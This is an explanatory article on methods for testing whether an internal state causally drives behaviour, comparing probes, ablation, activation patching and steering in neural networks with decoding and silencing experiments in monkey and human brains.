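# How to show that an internal representation drives a system's behaviour

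## What it means for a representation to drive behaviour

In neuroscience and AI research, a representation is an internal state of a system that researchers take to stand for something, such as an object in view, the grammatical number of a noun, or the system's own next move. Both fields have good methods for finding such states. Showing that behaviour depends on one is harder, because a state can carry information about the world without affecting what the system does. Tests for this dependence come from laboratory work on animals and from interpretability, the study of the inner workings of artificial neural networks.

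### Brains, networks and their internal states

Nerve cells, or neurons, signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode beside a neuron can detect its spikes, and the number of spikes per second is the neuron's firing rate. Many neurons fire faster or slower depending on what the animal senses or is about to do, so neuroscientists often describe the state of a brain area by the firing rates of its neurons.

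An artificial neural network does arithmetic instead. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, breaks a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new lists from the old ones, partly by means of attention heads, components that move information from one token's position to another's. The numbers at a given layer are its activations. A single place in such a list also goes by the name of neuron, as in the survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. From the last layer the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the logits ℓ into probabilities:

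P(token i) = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

If only two tokens were possible, with logits of 2 and 1, their probabilities would be 73% and 27%. A sampling step draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the network runs again.

Philosophers separate the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical or numerical state, such as a pattern of firing rates or a list of activations, and the content is what that state stands for. *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* describes vehicles in the brain as the substrates that represent stimuli. Scientists accept roughly this division. When *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* gathered definitions from authors in the field, all but one said that a neural representation has a neural component and an environmental one.

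Researchers disagree about whether a system must use a state for that state to count as a representation. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) includes use in the definition. For example, a state represents ripeness only if it carries information about ripeness and later processes, such as the decision to eat the apple, use that information. Under this definition, researchers have to test the state's causal role before they can call it a representation. Many researchers apply the word more loosely, to any state that seems to stand for something, and they then need experiments to find out whether the system uses the state.

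### A working unit and an idle copy

The smallest network that shows the problem has one input x, two hidden units a and b, and one output y. The input is +1 or −1, equally often. Both hidden units copy the input, so a = x and b = x. The output y equals a.

A probe, meaning a separate classifier trained to predict a variable from internal states, recovers x perfectly from either unit a or unit b. On a run with x = +1, a, b and y are all +1. Manually reversing only b to −1 leaves y at +1, while reversing only a changes y to −1. Observing the undisturbed network could not have revealed this difference, because a and b have the same value on every run.

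This section uses the interventionist idea of cause, which the philosopher James Woodward did much to develop. Roughly, X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists Woodward's conditions for what counts as an intervention. The intervention must fix X completely, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as happens in a drug trial when the act of taking a pill helps patients but the drug inside does nothing. It must not depend on something that affects Y by another route. And it must leave Y's other causes unchanged.

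The encyclopedia's standard example is a barometer. Low pressure moves the needle and brings the storm, so the two are correlated, but moving the needle by hand doesn't bring a storm. If an experimenter set the needle according to the pressure, its position would still predict the weather, but the experiment would break the rule about independence. On this account, the size of a causal effect is the difference in Y between two settings of X in stated background circumstances. Moving a from −1 to +1 shifts y by 2, while the same move in b, which is like the barometer needle, shifts it by 0.

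### Four claims in one phrase

People who write that a representation drives behaviour may mean that changing this internal state can change the behaviour (influence), or that the behaviour fails without it (necessity). Some mean that the state's natural variation from one input to the next produces the changes in behaviour (natural control). Others mean that the state has its effect as a representation of one particular thing in the world or the task (content). Two small changes to the toy network show that some of the first three claims can be true while others are false.

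| Network | Unit changed | Sign reversed | Set to zero | Given its value from the opposite input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: y = a | a | output flips | output lost | output flips |
| Original: y = a | b | no change | no change | no change |
| With a backup: y = a, or b whenever a is zero | a | output flips | no change | output flips |
| With a gate: y = a × c, where c is always +1 | c | output flips | output lost | no change |

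Influence is the easiest to establish. An experimenter activates the state from outside, by stimulating neurons or adding numbers to a network's activations, and watches the output. If the output changes, some path leads from the state to the behaviour, but this doesn't show that the system ordinarily uses that path. Finding no change does not rule out influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a cause that acts on its effect by two routes of equal and opposite strength. Altering the cause alone doesn't change the effect, and the influence appears only when the experimenter also holds fixed the intermediate step on one route.

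Removal tests provide evidence about whether a component is necessary, but they can mislead about whether it drives the output. In the network with a backup, unit a supplies the output on every normal run, yet deleting it doesn't change the output because b takes over. Genes can work the same way, with one gene complex silent until another fails. According to the encyclopedia, geneticists deal with this by combining interventions, first holding the backup inactive and then varying the main gene. Removal tests can also mislead when neither unit is a backup. Suppose y is +1 whenever either a or b is positive. On the input +1, both units push the output up, so silencing either one alone changes nothing. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that methods that alter one component and compare outputs will systematically miss such overdetermined causes, in which several similar causes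 act at once.

A state can have influence and be necessary but lack natural control, like c in the gate. Reversing c flips the output and removing c destroys it, but c is +1 on every input the network meets, so c cannot be why the output differs between inputs. Researchers can test for natural control by replacing a state with the value it takes on a different input, which keeps the change within the range the system produces by itself. Replacing a in this way produces the other input's output, while replacing c has no effect.

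Neuroscientists have also tried to estimate natural control from recordings alone. *MINT*, a software toolbox, includes a measure called intersection information, the part of a neural signal that concerns both the stimulus and the animal's choice. It is meant to estimate how much of the encoded information the animal reads out to guide its behaviour, and it improves on measuring stimulus information alone because it discounts information unrelated to the choice. However, it cannot distinguish a from b. It is calculated from the joint probabilities of stimulus, activity and choice, which are identical for the two units, so any score based on them must be identical too.

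None of these tests can settle the claim about content. Suppose that x is +1 for photographs of dogs, and that every dog in the collection stands on grass. Unit a drives the output, but it could represent either dogs or grass, and reversing, deleting or swapping its value gives the same results in both cases. Testing which it represents requires photographs that contain only one of the two, such as a dog on sand, to see whether both the unit and the behaviour follow the dog or the grass. Mueller and colleagues give an example with more at stake, in which a language model refuses a request and the state behind the refusal may track toxicity or merely the mention of a demographic group. If it tracks the mention of a group, the model would refuse harmless questions and could let harmful ones through. *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity* quotes a more general argument for caring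 about content, that even a complete list of neural causes doesn't explain why a certain pattern goes with a certain behaviour until one knows what in the environment the pattern is about.

### Pearl's three levels

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Judea Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions by the kind of information needed to answer them.

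Association, the lowest level, is what we can learn about Y by observing X, written P(y | x). For example, a shop finds that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. In the toy network, b and y always agree, so P(y = +1 | b = +1) = 1.

Intervention concerns what happens to Y when somebody sets X, written P(y | do(x)), or P(y | do(x), z) when one also observes another fact z. For example, old sales records don't show what doubling a price will do to sales, because past high prices came about in other circumstances. In the toy network, P(y = +1 | do(b = +1)) = 1/2, because b gives no information about x once it is set by hand, and x is +1 half the time. For the working unit, P(y = +1 | do(a = +1)) = 1.

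Counterfactuals are the top level of Pearl's causal hierarchy, and they concern a case that has already happened. P(y_x | x′, y′) is the probability that the outcome would have been y if X had been x, given that X was actually x′ and the outcome was y′. In Pearl's example, Joe had two years of college and earns a known salary, and the counterfactual is what he would earn if he had finished college.

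Answers at a higher level yield answers at the lower ones, but never the reverse. For example, knowing the average effects of interventions is not enough to answer counterfactual questions about a particular run. Suppose u is +1 or −1 with equal probability, drawn afresh on each run, and compare a network in which y = u with one in which y = a × u. Whether a is set to +1 or −1, both networks output +1 half the time, so averages from experiments on a cannot distinguish them. Yet on a run with a = +1 and y = +1, reversing a would have flipped the output only in the second network. For the same reason, a drug that does nothing can look the same in a trial as one that cures half its takers and harms the other half.

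### Do interpretability claims outrun their evidence?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply these levels to interpretability and find that researchers often claim more than their methods support. Their example is a language model that refuses some requests. If a probe predicts refusal from the activations at some layer, then refusal is decodable there, but the activations may not cause it, since an earlier state might affect both. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, then the layer has an effect under the conditions tested. This doesn't show that the layer is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the finding will hold up against new attempts to trick the model. A counterfactual finding would identify which change inside the network would have turned a particular harmful answer the model gave into a refusal.

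In one comparison of the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them, 53.5% of the 185 claims that could be scored can be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supports. That reading was one level too strong for 41.1% of the scored claims, typically where a paper reported an intervention in words such as "performs" or "the circuit". It was two levels too strong for 12.4%, typically where a paper reported a probe as showing what a model "encodes".

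These figures measure how papers phrase their claims, and they depend on a codebook. The codebook puts "encodes" and "represents" at the counterfactual level, though Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many authors use "encodes" to mean only "is decodable from". Treating 12 claims with purely conventional wording as harmless lowers the share to 47.0%. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main annotation under human oversight, and seven models scored the claims again with moderate agreement (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Joshi and colleagues also warn against citing the result as a sign that the findings themselves are untrustworthy. Despite these limits, the same verb describes a probe result in one paper and an intervention result in another, so readers have to check the method to know what a claim means.

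### Rerunning a network on the same input

Joshi and colleagues go further and say that counterfactual claims about language models "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". They follow Pearl's three steps for computing a counterfactual: abduction infers the hidden factors that shaped the observed run, action changes the state in question, and prediction recomputes the outcome with the hidden factors held fixed. They imagine a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have written if its fifth layer had held the activations from "The Colosseum is in". The usual experiment, activation patching, copies a state from one run into another. In their view, this performs only the action step, because abduction and prediction require a structural model, which is a set of equations that determines every variable from its causes.

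This understates what can be shown about the activations themselves. A trained network is a set of equations that fixes every variable from its causes, and the experimenter has all of them. Mueller and colleagues call the network's computation graph, by definition, the full causal graph from input to output. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) treats a transformer the same way, writing Y(u | do(Z = z′)) for the output in context u when the internal state Z is set to z′. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) does so for simpler networks and carries out all three of Pearl's steps inside one, by changing the input and passing it through the unchanged weights. The abduction step leaves nothing to infer because the weights and prompt are already known. If the experimenter reruns the Eiffel Tower prompt with the fifth layer overwritten, the resulting logits are the counterfactual logits.

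Pearl's own reason for the barrier between the upper two levels is practical: "we cannot re-run an experiment on subjects who were treated with a drug". That is true of patients, and of animals in a laboratory. A mouse that has heard a tone once is a slightly different mouse when it hears the tone again, so neuroscientists compare averages over many trials with and without an intervention, and an average can hide what the coin example hides. Interpretability's standard measure has no such trouble. The indirect effect of a state V, in Mueller and colleagues' notation, is

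IE = m(V = v | X = x) − m(do(V = v′) | X = x)

where m is some number computed from the output. Both terms concern the same input x. In the toy network at x = +1, with the reversed value as v′ and the output as m, the indirect effect is 2 for unit a and 0 for unit b, and each figure is a fact about that very run.

This also weakens part of the argument from the survey of wording. Joshi and colleagues define necessity for a single prompt to mean that zeroing the state would have changed this output. They class that claim as counterfactual, but class removing a component as only an intervention. Under these definitions, any paper that removes a component and calls it necessary has a gap between its claim and its evidence. But zeroing the state and rerunning the prompt directly tests necessity as they define it. Papers mostly report averages over many prompts, which don't establish necessity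 for each one, but anyone with the model can check the per-prompt results. The gap is still serious when a paper uses a probe in place of an intervention, or when it writes "the circuit" in a way that implies no other circuit would do.

A rerun can still be compared with the original when sampling is random, as long as the randomness is held fixed. The input determines the logits, but the sampled token also depends on chance. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) separate the two with the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. Each token is exactly as likely as in ordinary sampling, but all the randomness is in the added numbers. Suppose "Paris" and "Rome" have logits of 2.0 and 1.0 and draw noise of 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 2.3 and 1.9,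 so the model writes "Paris". If an intervention changes the logits to 1.0 and 1.5, the same noise gives totals of 1.3 and 2.4, so the model would have written "Rome". By keeping the noise fixed, Ravfogel and colleagues could see side effects of popular interventions, including some edits aimed at gender that also changed unrelated completions. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) records the noise from one generation and reuses it after changing the prompt.

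They also cannot be verified from a finished text alone. Without a record of the noise, one has to infer it from an assumed sampling procedure, and two procedures can give the same probabilities under every intervention but different answers about what this text would have been.

Hardware sets a smaller limit on exact reruns. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a language model's forward pass, the computation from input to logits, gives identical results when the server processes identical requests. The results shift slightly with the number of requests the server handles together, so a public service can answer the same question differently even with sampling switched off. A researcher who wants an exact rerun must also control that number.

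The objection from Joshi and colleagues still applies to counterfactuals about content. A rerun settles "Had layer five held these numbers, the output would have been 'Rome'", because that statement is about a vehicle. A rerun alone cannot settle "Had the model taken the landmark to be in Italy, it would have written 'Rome'", because countless settings of the activations might count as taking the landmark to be in Italy, and they need not all lead to the same output. Choosing among them requires a tested account of which states stand for which things, which the network's equations do not contain.

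## Reading information from an internal state, and why that does not show use

Researchers usually start by checking whether they can read a variable from the system's internal states. If they can, the variable is decodable, and the state becomes a candidate cause of behaviour. The main tool is the probe, and most researchers begin with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state.

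### Training and testing a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether the tenth layer of a language model carries the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. They collect 1,000 sentences, label each one singular or plural, run them through the model and save the tenth-layer activations. The model stays as it is, and only the probe changes during training. A logistic probe turns an activation h into a probability:

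P(plural) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If an activation has only two numbers, h = (1, 0.5), and the probe has weights w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5, the weighted sum plus b is 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. Since σ(2) is 0.88, the probe gives an 88% chance that the subject is plural. Training adjusts w and b to raise the probability the probe assigns to the correct labels.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, so a probe can fit chance patterns in its training sentences. Researchers therefore train the probe on, say, 700 sentences, use another 100 to choose settings such as which layer to read, and keep the last 200 for the final score. Choosing the layer by its score on those last 200 would inflate the result. It also helps if no noun in the test sentences appears in training, because otherwise the probe may only be recognising individual nouns such as "dogs".

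Accuracy is the share of test cases the probe labels correctly. It can be misleadingly high when one label is common. If 95% of subjects are singular, a probe that always answers "singular" scores 95%. Many papers therefore report AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three plural sentences score 2.0, 0.9 and 0.4, and three singular ones score 0.6, −0.3 and −1.2. The plural sentence scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Random guessing gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

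The right chance level is not always obvious, and the choice can decide the result. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave language models prompts that pair, for example, six names with six tasks, followed by distracting text and a question about one of the names. There are 25 possible tasks, so a blind guess is right 4% of the time. But a probe that detects only which six tasks the prompt mentions, and not which name goes with which task, is right 17% of the time. When they probed four code-writing models for the final value of a variable in a real program, three of the four probes reached about three times the looser baseline, but none clearly beat the stricter one.

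Labels can also be confounded, meaning that they correlate with something else in the data that the probe can read instead. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) probed π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They probed for task progress, the fraction of the job still to do. Their first probe had an R² of 0.95, meaning that it accounted for 95% of the variation in progress. They then kept the images the same but changed the instruction, for example from putting the pear on the plate to putting the apple on it. The arm was now making no progress on the task in the instruction, but the probe's output hardly changed, probably because it relied on the images alone.

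Bhardwaj and colleagues call the first result weak decodability, and reserve strong decodability for a probe that still works when the relevant part of the input changes. They retrained the probe at a later layer using examples with swapped instructions, which they labelled as no progress. The retrained probe responded to the instruction, but its R² on ordinary runs fell to 0.33. A probe could also pass this test by detecting a mismatch between the instruction and the scene, without tracking progress on the new task.

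### Control tasks

A flexible probe may also learn the task itself, given enough training data, and use the activations only to identify each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and the standard task of labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed, so "dog" might get label 17 in every sentence. No fact about language links "dog" to 17, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its label.

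They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. All the figures below are for ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have almost the same real accuracy, but the control shows that the large one could have reached much of its score by memorising words. Cutting the hidden units to ten reliably helped, but dropout, then the usual way to keep probes simple, did not.

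Selectivity also reversed the ranking of two ELMo layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which gives a probe there an advantage that has little to do with grammar.

Later work found faults in the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, while the control task gives it one label everywhere. Pure memorisation is therefore the best way to solve the task, which makes it little like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity gave the wrong ranking. A probe that used prompts instead of a separate classifier reached 74% on the control task and ranked worst by selectivity, although the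 paper's other checks pointed the opposite way. The mistake is to assume that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Those labels depend on word identity, which the activations carry, so the control score partly measures the activations too.

Researchers still use controls, and the better ones test for the particular shortcut a probe could take in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict, from a state recorded during a model's written reasoning, whether patching with that state will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states, so a probe could do well by detecting only the state's position in the text. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, so that position gives the real probes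 no advantage over the control. The real probes beat this second control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That is reasonable if "encodes" means "carries in a form a simple probe can read". But high selectivity does not show whether the system uses the representation. In the toy network with a working unit and an idle copy, a probe on the idle copy would be just as selective as one on the working unit.

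### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists met the same problem in brain imaging. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, typically more than two millimetres on a side. Researchers train classifiers to identify what a person is seeing from the pattern across voxels. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) argues that many of these researchers rely on a principle it names the decoder's dictum: if information can be decoded from a pattern of activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information.

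A serious argument for the dictum is that if a brain area represents something, later areas must be able to read it. A downstream neuron plausibly takes something like a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear classifier does, so a successful linear classifier would serve as a proxy for the brain's own reader. Ritchie and colleagues reply that a classifier can share this general form with the brain's reader without using the same information. They call linear classifiers "greedy" because these classifiers exploit any difference they can find between conditions.

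Decoding accuracy can be a misleading measure of how strongly a brain area represents something. In area MT of the visual cortex, most neurons respond to the direction of motion, while in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, fewer than half do. Yet one imaging study decoded motion from V1 with 86% accuracy and from MT with only 65%. The likely reason is a bias in how V1 responds across the visual field, which shows up at the scale of voxels. Imaging researchers also failed to decode the identity of a face from one part of the macaque brain, although recordings from single neurons show that it is strongly represented there.

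Part of this critique concerns coarse measurement, which isn't a problem in artificial networks because researchers can record every activation exactly. But a classifier trained on those activations can still use any information that helps it predict the label, whether or not the network uses that information.

An obvious improvement is to test whether the decoded information correlates with good performance. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, scanned people during a shape-discrimination task. They could decode shape category both from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital cortex, a later region involved in recognising objects. The pattern was stronger on correct trials in the lateral occipital cortex, but not in the early areas. They concluded that the brain reads out only some patterns during the task. *Is neuroimaging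 measuring information in the brain?* draws the distinction in terms of who receives the information, since a pattern can inform an experimenter without informing the rest of the cortex.

The result depends on which behaviour one measures. *Multivariate Patterns in Object-Selective Cortex Dissociate Perceptual and Physical Shape Similarity* notes that Williams and colleagues found the link to performance in one part of the lateral occipital cortex (LO) but not in another (pFs). Its own experiment compared brain patterns with how similar the shapes looked to people, and the two matched in pFs but not in LO.

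A link to performance doesn't establish use either. A person who is paying attention may have both a clearer pattern in the lateral occipital cortex and a better chance of answering correctly. Ritchie and colleagues similarly point out that the information in a region can correlate with the information the brain uses, even if the brain doesn't get it from that region. They recommend tying the structure of the activity to a psychological model of the behaviour. For example, some studies found that people categorised an object faster when its activity pattern lay further from the classifier's boundary. This is better evidence than accuracy alone, but Ritchie and colleagues don't present it as sufficient. An exact copy of the pattern the brain uses would have the same distances, and so would predict the same reaction times, even if the brain never read the copy.

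### Why a state can predict behaviour without causing it

When a state predicts what a system does, there are at least three explanations that compete with the claim that it drives the behaviour:

- **Common cause:** something earlier affects both the state and the behaviour, as with the barometer and the storm.
- **Feedback:** the decision forms elsewhere and then changes the state.
- **Unread copy:** the state duplicates information that reaches the behaviour by another path.

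*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) describes a case in which a common cause linked an internal signal to behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google. The study concerned the realization effect, the finding that people take different risks depending on whether an earlier gain or loss is still on paper or has been settled. At the model's 18th layer, Walsh and Barkett found a direction that separates the two situations, including in new prompts written by a different model. Across all prompts, an increase of one standard deviation in the signal along this direction went with a wager 84.44 Swiss francs higher. But the prompts also differed in topic, in the amounts at stake and in whether they described a gain or a loss. Adjusting for such features reduced the figure to 5.21 francs, which was indistinguishable from zero. Between matched prompts that differed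 only in whether the outcome was settled, the change in the signal was almost unrelated to the change in the wager (a correlation of 0.07).

Neuroscientists have long tried to remove the most obvious common cause, the stimulus, by holding it constant. Choice probability measures how well a neuron's activity predicts an animal's decision when the stimulus is the same. It is an AUROC, with the animal's choices as the labels. Suppose a neuron responds most to rightward motion, and an experimenter picks at random one trial on which the monkey chose right and one on which it chose left. The choice probability is the chance that the neuron was more active on the first. Values in sensory areas are mostly below 0.6.

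Researchers first took a choice probability above 0.5 as a sign that random fluctuations in sensory neurons influence the decision. They later favoured feedback, in which the forming decision alters the activity of the sensory neurons. A third factor, such as the reward on the previous trial, could also affect both the neurons and the decision. Timing does not reliably separate these explanations, because feedback is expected to arrive later but often doesn't.

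### Silencing the neurons but not their inputs

In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach, re-analysing recordings from four monkeys. Two monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving while electrodes recorded from MT. The other two judged whether a noisy pattern was circular or radial while electrodes recorded from V4, an area that responds to form. In each of the 14 sessions, the experimenters then injected muscimol, a drug that stops nearby neurons from spiking.

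Besides spikes, the electrodes picked up the local field potential, the slower voltage fluctuations of the surrounding tissue. These continue when local spiking stops, because they partly reflect signals arriving from elsewhere. So Hou and colleagues could measure choice probability in the same place with and without local spiking. They split the field potential into frequency bands and compared it across trials of matched difficulty, using the period from 50 to 250 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared.

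| Frequency band | MT, before → after | V4, before → after | All four monkeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| High gamma (70–150 Hz) | 0.509 → 0.499 | 0.532 → 0.503 | 0.521 → 0.501 |
| Low gamma (30–70 Hz) | 0.517 → 0.518 | 0.535 → 0.524 | 0.526 → 0.521 |

Before the injection, both bands predicted the choice slightly but reliably. Afterwards, high gamma predicted it no better than chance, while low gamma predicted it almost as well as before. The drug weakened the overall response to the stimulus by 76%, about equally at all frequencies, so a general loss of signal doesn't explain why only one band stopped predicting the choice. Timing would not have revealed the difference, because the choice signals appeared about 101 milliseconds after the stimulus in high gamma and 110 in low gamma, a gap too small to be reliable.

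The low-gamma result is more informative, because the signal still predicted the choice after the injection, when local neurons were silent. Nothing recorded there could then affect the choice through those neurons' spikes, so the remaining correlation must come from feedback or from a source shared with other areas. Hou and colleagues accept both possibilities, and note that a shared source could itself be sensory activity that informs the decision.

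The disappearance of the high-gamma signal is harder to interpret. Hou and colleagues call it "consistent with a causal role", and it supports no stronger claim. High-gamma activity closely tracks local spiking. If the decision were altering these neurons by feedback, their spikes would carry a choice signal, high gamma would reflect it, and muscimol would still abolish it. Silencing the area also made the monkeys worse at the task, so MT and V4 do contribute. But an area can matter to the task even if the fluctuations measured in its high-gamma band don't affect which choice the monkey makes on a given trial.

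Activity in a lower band, from 5 to 30 Hz, gave an example of a third factor. In three of the four monkeys, this activity before the stimulus appeared was more closely correlated with the coming choice after an unrewarded trial than after a rewarded one. In monkey L, the choice probability was 0.522 after no reward and 0.487 after a reward. The correlation remained after the injection, so it too did not depend on local spikes.

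### The best direction for reading may be the wrong one to push

In an artificial network, experimenters can push activity along the direction a probe reads and watch the output. Langdon and Engel (2025) did this in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, using a recurrent network of 50 units that feed back into each other over time. The network performed a task borrowed from experiments on monkeys. On each trial it received a cue and then a stimulus with a colour and a direction of motion. Depending on the cue, it had to choose left or right based on either the colour or the motion, and ignore the other.

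They wanted to know what happens to the feature the network should ignore. Earlier analyses of monkeys' prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in flexible decisions, had found it almost as strongly represented as the relevant feature. That seemed to rule out the simple idea that the brain suppresses it. Those analyses looked for directions in neural activity that correlate with each feature. Langdon and Engel instead fitted a small circuit to the activity and the behaviour together. The model writes the activity y of all the units as

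y = Qx, with ẋ = −x + f(w_rec x + w_in u) and output z = w_out x

Here x holds the activity of eight nodes (two each for context, colour, motion and choice) and u is the input. The function f sets negative values to zero, and ẋ is the rate at which x changes. The matrix w_rec holds the connections between nodes, and Q spreads each node's activity over the 50 units. The fitted circuit accounted for 96% of the variation in the network's activity. Its context nodes inhibit the nodes for the irrelevant feature. When Langdon and Engel weakened the matching connections in the full network, the network began to respond to the irrelevant colour, as the fitted circuit predicted.

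They then trained a linear decoder to read motion from the same network. Along the decoder's direction, motion was just as visible on colour trials as on motion trials, but along the circuit's motion direction, the signal shrank on colour trials. To find out which direction mattered, they pushed the activity along each one by the same amount on motion trials. A push along the circuit's direction moved the network's choices toward the right, as real rightward motion would. A push along the decoder's direction had little effect, so the irrelevant motion signal that the decoder could read on colour trials did not drive the choices.

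The decoder's direction failed even though motion did determine the network's choices on those trials. An example with two units shows how this can happen. Let v be the variable of interest, +1 or −1, and let n be an unrelated signal. One unit carries p = v + n, the other carries q = n, and the output is p + q. A probe can recover v perfectly by computing p − q, which cancels n. Pushing along the probe's direction raises p and lowers q by equal amounts, so the output doesn't change. But v does drive the output, which equals v + 2n, so changing v from −1 to +1 with n fixed raises it by 2.

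In the same example, the average activation for v = +1 differs from the average for v = −1 by (2, 0), and shifting the activation along that difference does change the output. Probe weights point in whatever direction best separates the labels, including directions that cancel noise, so they may not point in the direction the activation moves when the variable changes.

Langdon and Engel also fitted their circuit to the monkey recordings and again found that the irrelevant feature was suppressed along the circuit's directions. They could not manipulate those neurons, so they examined errors as the nearest substitute. Suppression was weaker on trials the monkeys got wrong, as their account predicts. This is still a correlation, and the model accounted for only 11% of the variation in one monkey's neural activity and 7% in the other's.

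### Readable early, with little effect when pushed

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, compared reading and pushing over the course of training in Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers released many saved versions, or checkpoints, from each training run. Xun tested six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each, on four kinds of task.

Probes could read the target variable almost perfectly from the first checkpoint tested, step 1,000 of 143,000, with an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every model size. The models' answers came to reflect the variable much later. Xun scored each answer as the correct token's logit minus the highest competing logit, then used AUROC to measure how well this score separated the labels. In the 12-billion-parameter model, this AUROC rose from 0.524 at step 1,000 to 0.909 at the end of training.

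To test whether the probe's direction affected the answer, Xun scaled it to length 1, added it to the activations at the layer where the probe read them, and measured the average change in the answer score. Xun then did the same with random directions of the same length, and counted an effect as real if it was at least two standard deviations from the random average. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was within the range of the random directions. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, adding the probe's direction moved the answer the wrong way. It helped only in the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect was gone by step 16,000. About two of the 48 results would cross the threshold by chance.

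Xun concludes that models become readable well before they become steerable, and that the internal signal grows while the output relies on it less and less. The gap between the probes and the answers early in training is real, but a probe that beats the model's answers has not necessarily found information that the output lacks. Ravulapalli and Chadha show how a model can answer wrongly while its logits still contain the answer. Suppose the logits are (0, −2) when the correct label is 0 and (0, −1) when it is 1. The model always picks the first option, but the correct label can be read from the second logit. When they compared a probe on Pythia-1.4B's final state with one trained on its logits, they detected no advantage for the final state on late-checkpoint errors.

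### Was Xun's push too small?

Xun anticipates this objection and answers that stronger pushes along the same direction also had no effect in the cells that showed none. That answers the objection only if the strengths tested reached the range where an effect would begin. A push of length 1 was not small compared with the usual size of the activity along the probe's direction. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the typical size of that activity was 0.038 at step 1,000 and 2.16 at the end, so the push was first about 26 times the usual size and finally about half of it. But a whole activation can be far larger than its component along one direction. If the probe found a direction with little activity, such as p − q in the two-unit example when n is large, a push that is large compared with that activity may still be tiny compared with the whole activation.

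The measurements were also too coarse to detect small effects in the largest models. Xun's noise floor, the typical effect size of a random push, rises from 0.004 in the smallest model to 0.029 and 0.033 in the two largest. The largest average effect of a probe-direction push in the study was 0.016. Xun treats an effect below the noise floor as unresolved, and by that standard none of the results at the two largest sizes shows that an effect is absent.

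Ravulapalli and Chadha used a much stronger intervention. On prompts where a Pythia model named the wrong task, they added a vector built from the probe's weights, pointing from the model's answer toward the probe's. They scaled the vector to half the length of the whole activation. In Pythia-1.4B at the end of training, this corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random vector of the same length corrected 21. Accuracy over all prompts rose from 32% to 75%.

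The comparison isn't exact, since the task, the choice of layer and the way of building the direction all differ from Xun's. Early in training, at step 1,000, the larger push also did no better than chance, correcting 3 of 324 errors against 5 for a random push. By step 8,000 it corrected 56 of 298, but a push toward the true answer instead of the probe's prediction corrected 239. Much of the weakness at that stage therefore came from the probe's wrong predictions, and the activations already had a strong influence on the output.

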